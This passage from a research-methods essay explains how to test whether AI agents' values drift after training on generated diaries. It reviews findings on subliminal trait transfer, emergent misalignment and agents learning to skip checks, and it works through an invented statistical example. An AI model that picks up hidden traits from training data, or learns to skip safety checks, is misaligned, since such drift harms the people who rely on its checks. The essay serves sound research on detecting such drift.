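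### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A generator may even pass on a trait that its text never mentions. In subliminal learning, a teacher model that prefers cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them starts to prefer cats too. A generator that tends to express strong views on workplace rules could conceivably pass them on to an agent trained on its diaries about broken printers.

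According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), this effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small number of added ones. The rank sets how many it adds. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one student model named wolves in 50.4% of responses under the prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with an empty prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

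Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that harmful behaviour transferred from teacher to student in more realistic conditions, even when the student wrote its own responses to harmless prompts and the teacher only indicated how probable it found them. The teacher determined where the student misbehaved most, and the data affected how much. These experiments also used LoRA, so they do not show that the effect would persist under full training.

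More varied text does not necessarily prevent transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, but can also occur between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also acquired traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's trait itself. A researcher who tests only for the generator's known preferences could miss these similar traits.

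The strength of a trait in the generator is also a poor guide to how much of it a student will pick up. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), teachers trained on first-person documents had stronger preferences than those trained on third-person documents, but passed less of them on to their students. The study compared each student with a control student trained on numbers from the teacher's original model, which had no added preference. A diary study could use the same control if the researcher suspects that a fine-tuned generator has a particular trait.

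### One source, several sources or people

Schaffelder and Gatt, who found slower vocabulary growth in generated text, also fine-tuned Llama models on answers from Llama alone, from four different models, or from humans. The table shows the results when the source models were about the same size as the trained model.

| Training data | Perplexity, 8B | Perplexity, 70B | Self-preference, 8B | Self-preference, 70B |
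|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One source | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| Four sources | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.159 | 0.126 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the original model predicts the trained model's answers, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. Self-preference is how much higher the trained model rated summaries by the original Llama than summaries by others. Using four sources instead of one closed only about 8% to 9% of the perplexity gap between one source and human data. It closed 17% of the self-preference gap for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one.

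The safety results had no such consistent direction. With small generators, training on one source tended to produce more responses that were both harmful and well written. For the 70B model, such responses became more common as the generators in a mixture got larger. Human data also weakened the models' safeguards, though it lowered the quality of the harmful responses.

The single source was always a Llama model, from the same family as the model being trained, while the mixture also included the styles and safety behavior of other developers' models. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of diversity, as Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge.

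Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, varied diversity more directly, creating seven levels by changing the number of story topics or the share of paraphrased questions. They trained three models on each level. More diverse data made the models better at predicting real text, but never as good as models trained on real data. The most varied stories were also less like real ones (KL divergence 3.02) than the least varied stories were (2.45). This is a reason not to add implausible days to diaries just to raise a diversity score. The study measured only how well models predicted text, so it doesn't show whether diversity increases or reduces value drift.

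### Where a learned behaviour shows up

A change in behaviour can spread to every situation or stay close to the training data. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 models that each learned one behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, under one fixed system prompt. The behaviour spread widely if the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but often did not if the prompt called for an unusual character. The further a prompt moved the model's activations from its default character, the less the behaviour spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. The instruction that precedes every diary could therefore affect how general the drift appears.

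When Askin and colleagues trained models directly on harmful responses, the harm carried over more to prompts with the same task, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same topic. If the training diaries are set in an office, a test that asks for a diary entry set in a hospital may therefore be too close to the training data.

Behaviour that is acceptable in one context can also become harmful when it carries over to another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models only on examples that were appropriate in their own context. In a different context, involving gender equality, misaligned responses rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Skipping a check on an order of printer paper may be sensible, but a habit of skipping checks would be dangerous in a pharmacy, and reading the diaries one by one would not reveal this risk.

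### Controls for a trained agent

The first control is a second agent trained on neutral diaries. These should match the main set as closely as they would in a study of agents that only read the diaries. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used a similar design for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, training a control model on the same prompts with harmless responses. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the prompts were not causing it.

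Another useful control is a copy of the agent trained on its own answers to the training prompts. If the copy's values shift as much as the main agent's, the training procedure is the likely cause. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), training a model on its own answers weakened its safety much less than training it on new answers did.

To test whether the generator's style causes the change in values, the researcher can ask people to retell the same events in their own words and train another agent on what they write. A similar change in that agent's values would show that the change doesn't depend on the generator's style. People will write fewer entries than a model, so the researcher should cut the generated set to the same size for this comparison.

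The researcher should train separate agents on diaries from different generators, because with a single agent trained on a mixture, they couldn't tell which generator caused a change. At least one generator should come from a different model family than the agent, to reduce the chance of hidden transfer. Each generator should write the diaries more than once, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the seed used in training.

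The researcher can add equal amounts of ordinary text to the main and neutral sets, and compare several levels, such as no ordinary text, a ratio of 1:0.1 and a ratio of 1:1. At each level, the researcher should also check how well the agent remembers facts from the diaries. If its memory and its change in values both shrink as ordinary text is added, the added text has probably just weakened the learning. If it remembers the facts but its values no longer change, the original effect may have depended on the narrowness of the text.

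The values test should use formats that are absent from the training data, such as multiple-choice questions, code review or tasks with tools. A change that appears in these formats is unlikely to be a learned way of writing diaries. The researcher should also include a test that resembles the diaries, since the other formats could miss a change that appears only in diary-like contexts. Domingues and colleagues leave questions from the training domain out of their tests and measure capability, coherence and refusals separately. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly across eight kinds of behaviour, which is a reason to report each value separately.

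Activation differences could provide a further check. The researcher would calculate δ for the agent trained on neutral diaries. This δ should mostly reflect the diaries' shared setting and style. The researcher would then restore the main agent's original activations along that direction and repeat the values test to see whether the change in values depends on it. If the change remains, that direction is probably not its cause. Minder and colleagues used this kind of replacement only to measure how well models predict text, so its use in a values test would also need checking.

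## A drift study worked through with numbers

This example shows how much each control can change the conclusion of a drift study. The study and its numbers are invented for illustration.

The researcher again wants to know whether long service in a careless office makes an agent more willing to skip checks. This time, a generator writes 200 histories of 500 entries each, 20 for each of ten scenarios, such as a warehouse, a travel agency and a dental practice. A separate copy of the agent reads each history, and the researcher scores that copy's willingness to skip checks on a five-point scale before and after. The researcher decided in advance that a shift of 0.10 would matter. The average shift is 0.10 towards skipping, and the 200 shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5.

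### Two hundred histories from ten scenarios

If the 200 histories were independent, the standard error of the average shift would be

0.5 / √200 = 0.035

The shift is 2.8 times its standard error. A ratio above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant, so many researchers would report drift at this point.

However, the 20 warehouse histories share a setting, a plan and probably some phrasing, so the agents that read them will tend to shift by similar amounts. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction:

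design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of histories per scenario. The intracluster correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, like the share between writers in the comparison of personas. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 200 histories carry as much information as about 69 independent ones (200 / 2.9). The standard error rises to 0.060 and the ratio falls to 1.7.

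| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 0.035 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 103 | 0.049 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 69 | 0.060 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 42 | 0.077 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.158 | 0.6 |

A ρ of 0.1 is plausible but far from certain. When trials assign whole clinics or teaching programmes, ρ usually lies between 0.01 and 0.10, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of excessive agreement with users in Google's Gemini models, measured a ρ of 0.171 among responses to the same prompt. Its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, so its published confidence intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. Its main effects remained after this was corrected.

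Asking each agent more questions does not add histories. If every agent answers 50 test questions, the researcher has 10,000 answers but still only 200 histories from ten scenarios, and should first average each agent's answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Rewording a scenario does not add a new scenario either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies this rule to test prompts, counting a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit.

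### Why ten scenarios call for a t test

The simplest correct analysis reduces the data to ten numbers, the average shift in each scenario. In this example, the ten averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and 0.19 / √10 gives the same standard error of 0.060. This method doesn't need a separate estimate of ρ, which would be very uncertain with ten scenarios.

But ten averages give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the ten scenarios happen to give similar averages, the standard error comes out too small and an ordinary shift looks significant. The t test allows for this by requiring a larger ratio, which for ten averages (nine degrees of freedom) is 2.26 instead of 1.96. The 95% interval for the shift is then 0.10 ± 2.26 × 0.060, or −0.04 to 0.24.

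Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend such a correction below about 40 clusters. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated trials of a treatment with no effect. With six clusters, two common uncorrected methods gave significant results in about 8% and 18% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. They also reanalysed a real trial of blood transfusion with 936 patients in six clusters. Although ρ was only 0.01, the p-value rose from below 0.001 when they ignored the clusters to 0.12 when they compared the six cluster averages. Comparisons of language models carry the same risk. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, reports a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% for panels of 11 to 20 models.

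The researcher could avoid this penalty by making a narrower claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all the similar questions that the set represents. If the claim covers only these ten scenarios, the differences between them no longer add uncertainty. The standard error is then about 0.034, and the shift is clearly above zero. That result would be legitimate, but few people care about a finding limited to ten invented offices.

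### Subtracting the neutral group

The researcher then gives another 200 agents neutral histories in which nobody skips a check, again 20 from each of ten scenarios. Their average shift is 0.08, with the same standard deviation and ρ. Most of the original 0.10 shift therefore appears even without skipped checks.

The remaining effect is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. Both averages are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is

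√(0.060² + 0.060²) = 0.085

Two groups of ten scenarios give 18 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.10, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.20.

This result does not show that the agent's values are stable. The interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.10, the shift the researcher said would matter, and an equal shift towards more checking. To claim stability, the researcher would need the whole interval to lie between −0.10 and 0.10. If the estimate stayed at 0.02, that would take about 45 scenarios per group.

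If each neutral scenario has a counterpart among the others, such as the same warehouse with and without skipped checks, the researcher can subtract within each pair. Miller recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions. If the paired averages had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 0.085 to 0.060. The interval would be −0.12 to 0.16, which is narrower but still inconclusive.

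The researcher could have foreseen the problem. Rutterford and colleagues' formula for the number of histories per group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants set a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.10, the answer is 392 × 2.9, or about 1,140 histories from 57 scenarios. With only five histories per scenario, the design effect is 1.4 and about 550 histories are enough, but they have to come from 110 scenarios.

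Writing more histories for the same ten scenarios would hardly help. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) point out in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that a trial with a fixed number of clusters has a smallest detectable difference, however many people each cluster contains. Here, even unlimited histories would reduce each group's standard error only from 0.060 to 0.050, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.2. Using twenty scenarios with ten histories each would reduce the standard error slightly further, to 0.049, without adding any histories.

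### A bias that more histories cannot remove

Adding new scenarios reduces the uncertainty but does not correct a bias that the generator introduces into all of them. Because this bias shifts every scenario in the same way, it does not raise ρ, and the standard error does not reflect it.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use a survey question to illustrate the general problem. The true average is 0.4, but a model's simulated answers average 0.6. The confidence interval from a handful of simulated answers is wide enough to include 0.4, but with 18 or more answers it no longer does, and further answers only narrow it around the wrong value. They estimate that GPT-4o's answers to American opinion questions were worth those of about 58 people, and that no model they tested was worth much more than 20 people on school mathematics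 questions. Nobody has made a similar estimate for work histories.

Subtracting the neutral group's result does not remove the effect of the habit if the generator matches its closing lessons to the events. Suppose the careless histories end with advice to check, which makes those agents 0.10 less willing to skip checks, while the neutral lessons have no effect. If the skipped checks themselves make the agents 0.12 more willing, the study will measure a shift of 0.02. With 1,000 scenarios per group from the same generator, the interval would be about 0.003 to 0.037, so the result would be statistically significant even though the interval excludes the correct value of 0.12.

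A second generator without the habit would reveal this bias, but two are too few to estimate how much the effect varies across generators.

A small set of real logs is also useful. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared answers from six models with the World Values Survey and found that samples of 16 people were more accurate than the synthetic data in over 86% of cases. But drift is harder to measure than an average opinion. Sixteen independent logs would give a standard error of 0.125 for the shift, so they could reveal only a large discrepancy.

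### An event that the generator leaves out

Suppose that in 1% of real entries, a manager orders the worker to skip a check. The chance that such an order appears at least once in n independent entries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01, the chance that a history of 500 entries contains at least one such order is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. If the generator tends to leave out conflict and writes such an order in only 0.01% of entries, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^500, or 4.9%. About 199 of 200 real histories would contain an order, compared with about 10 of the 200 generated ones.

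Now suppose that reading one or more such orders shifts an agent by 0.50, and that the careless histories otherwise have the same effect as the neutral ones. The average effect would be 0.50 × 0.993, or about 0.50, with real histories, and 0.50 × 0.049, or about 0.02, with generated ones. The study's remaining effect of 0.02 is therefore what a researcher would expect from an agent that is highly susceptible to such orders but whose history almost never contained one. The interval of −0.16 to 0.20 describes only the effect of the generated histories, so it would not rule out an effect of 0.50 with real ones, even though it would appear to.

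Counting the orders before any agent reads the histories would reveal the problem. The 200 histories contain 100,000 entries, which should include about 1,000 orders but include only about 10. If a pilot of 500 entries contains no orders, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on the generator's rate at about 3/500, or 0.6%, which is already below the real rate of 1%. A pilot this small cannot show how far below. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates for safety tests that ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes almost 30,000 trials without an event.

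These calculations treat entries as independent, but real events often cluster. If orders came in runs of ten consecutive entries, 500 entries would contain only 50 independent chances, and the probability of at least one order would fall from 99.3% to about 39%. The 1% rate is also an estimate, since five orders in 500 real entries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The researcher should therefore have a program place the orders in the plan at several rates within that range, in realistic runs, and then check that the generator wrote them.

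### The verdict and what to report

| Step | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the histories as independent | 0.10, ratio 2.8 | Discard this analysis |
| Compare scenario averages with a t test | 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.24) | Claim no shift beyond these ten scenarios |
| Subtract the neutral group | 0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) | Claim neither drift nor stability |
| Look for a second generator or real logs | None in this study | Limit any conclusion to this generator |
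| Count the manager's orders | About 10 instead of 1,000 | Rewrite the histories and repeat the study |

The study is inconclusive. A repeat needs more scenarios and a plan that includes the orders. The count comes last in the table because it overturns the result, but a real study should do it first, since it takes little work and can save the whole experiment.

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists what such studies should report, including the unit of analysis, the number of clusters and the rule for stopping. The stopping rule is especially important with generated text, because a researcher can cheaply add histories until the result becomes significant. For a drift study, the report should contain:

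- the smallest shift that matters, the planned number of scenarios and the stopping rule, all fixed before the first result
- the number of scenarios, histories and test answers, and which of these the analysis treats as independent
- ρ, the design effect and the effective sample size, with the result for a higher and a lower ρ
- the shift in each group and the difference between them, each with a 95% interval and the degrees of freedom
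- every value tested, since ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm
- the generator's name, version, settings and full prompts, with the dates of use
- the diversity of the generated and real histories on the same measures
- the planned and actual number of key events in each group, beside their rate in real records
- the results for each generator and for any real logs, shown separately.
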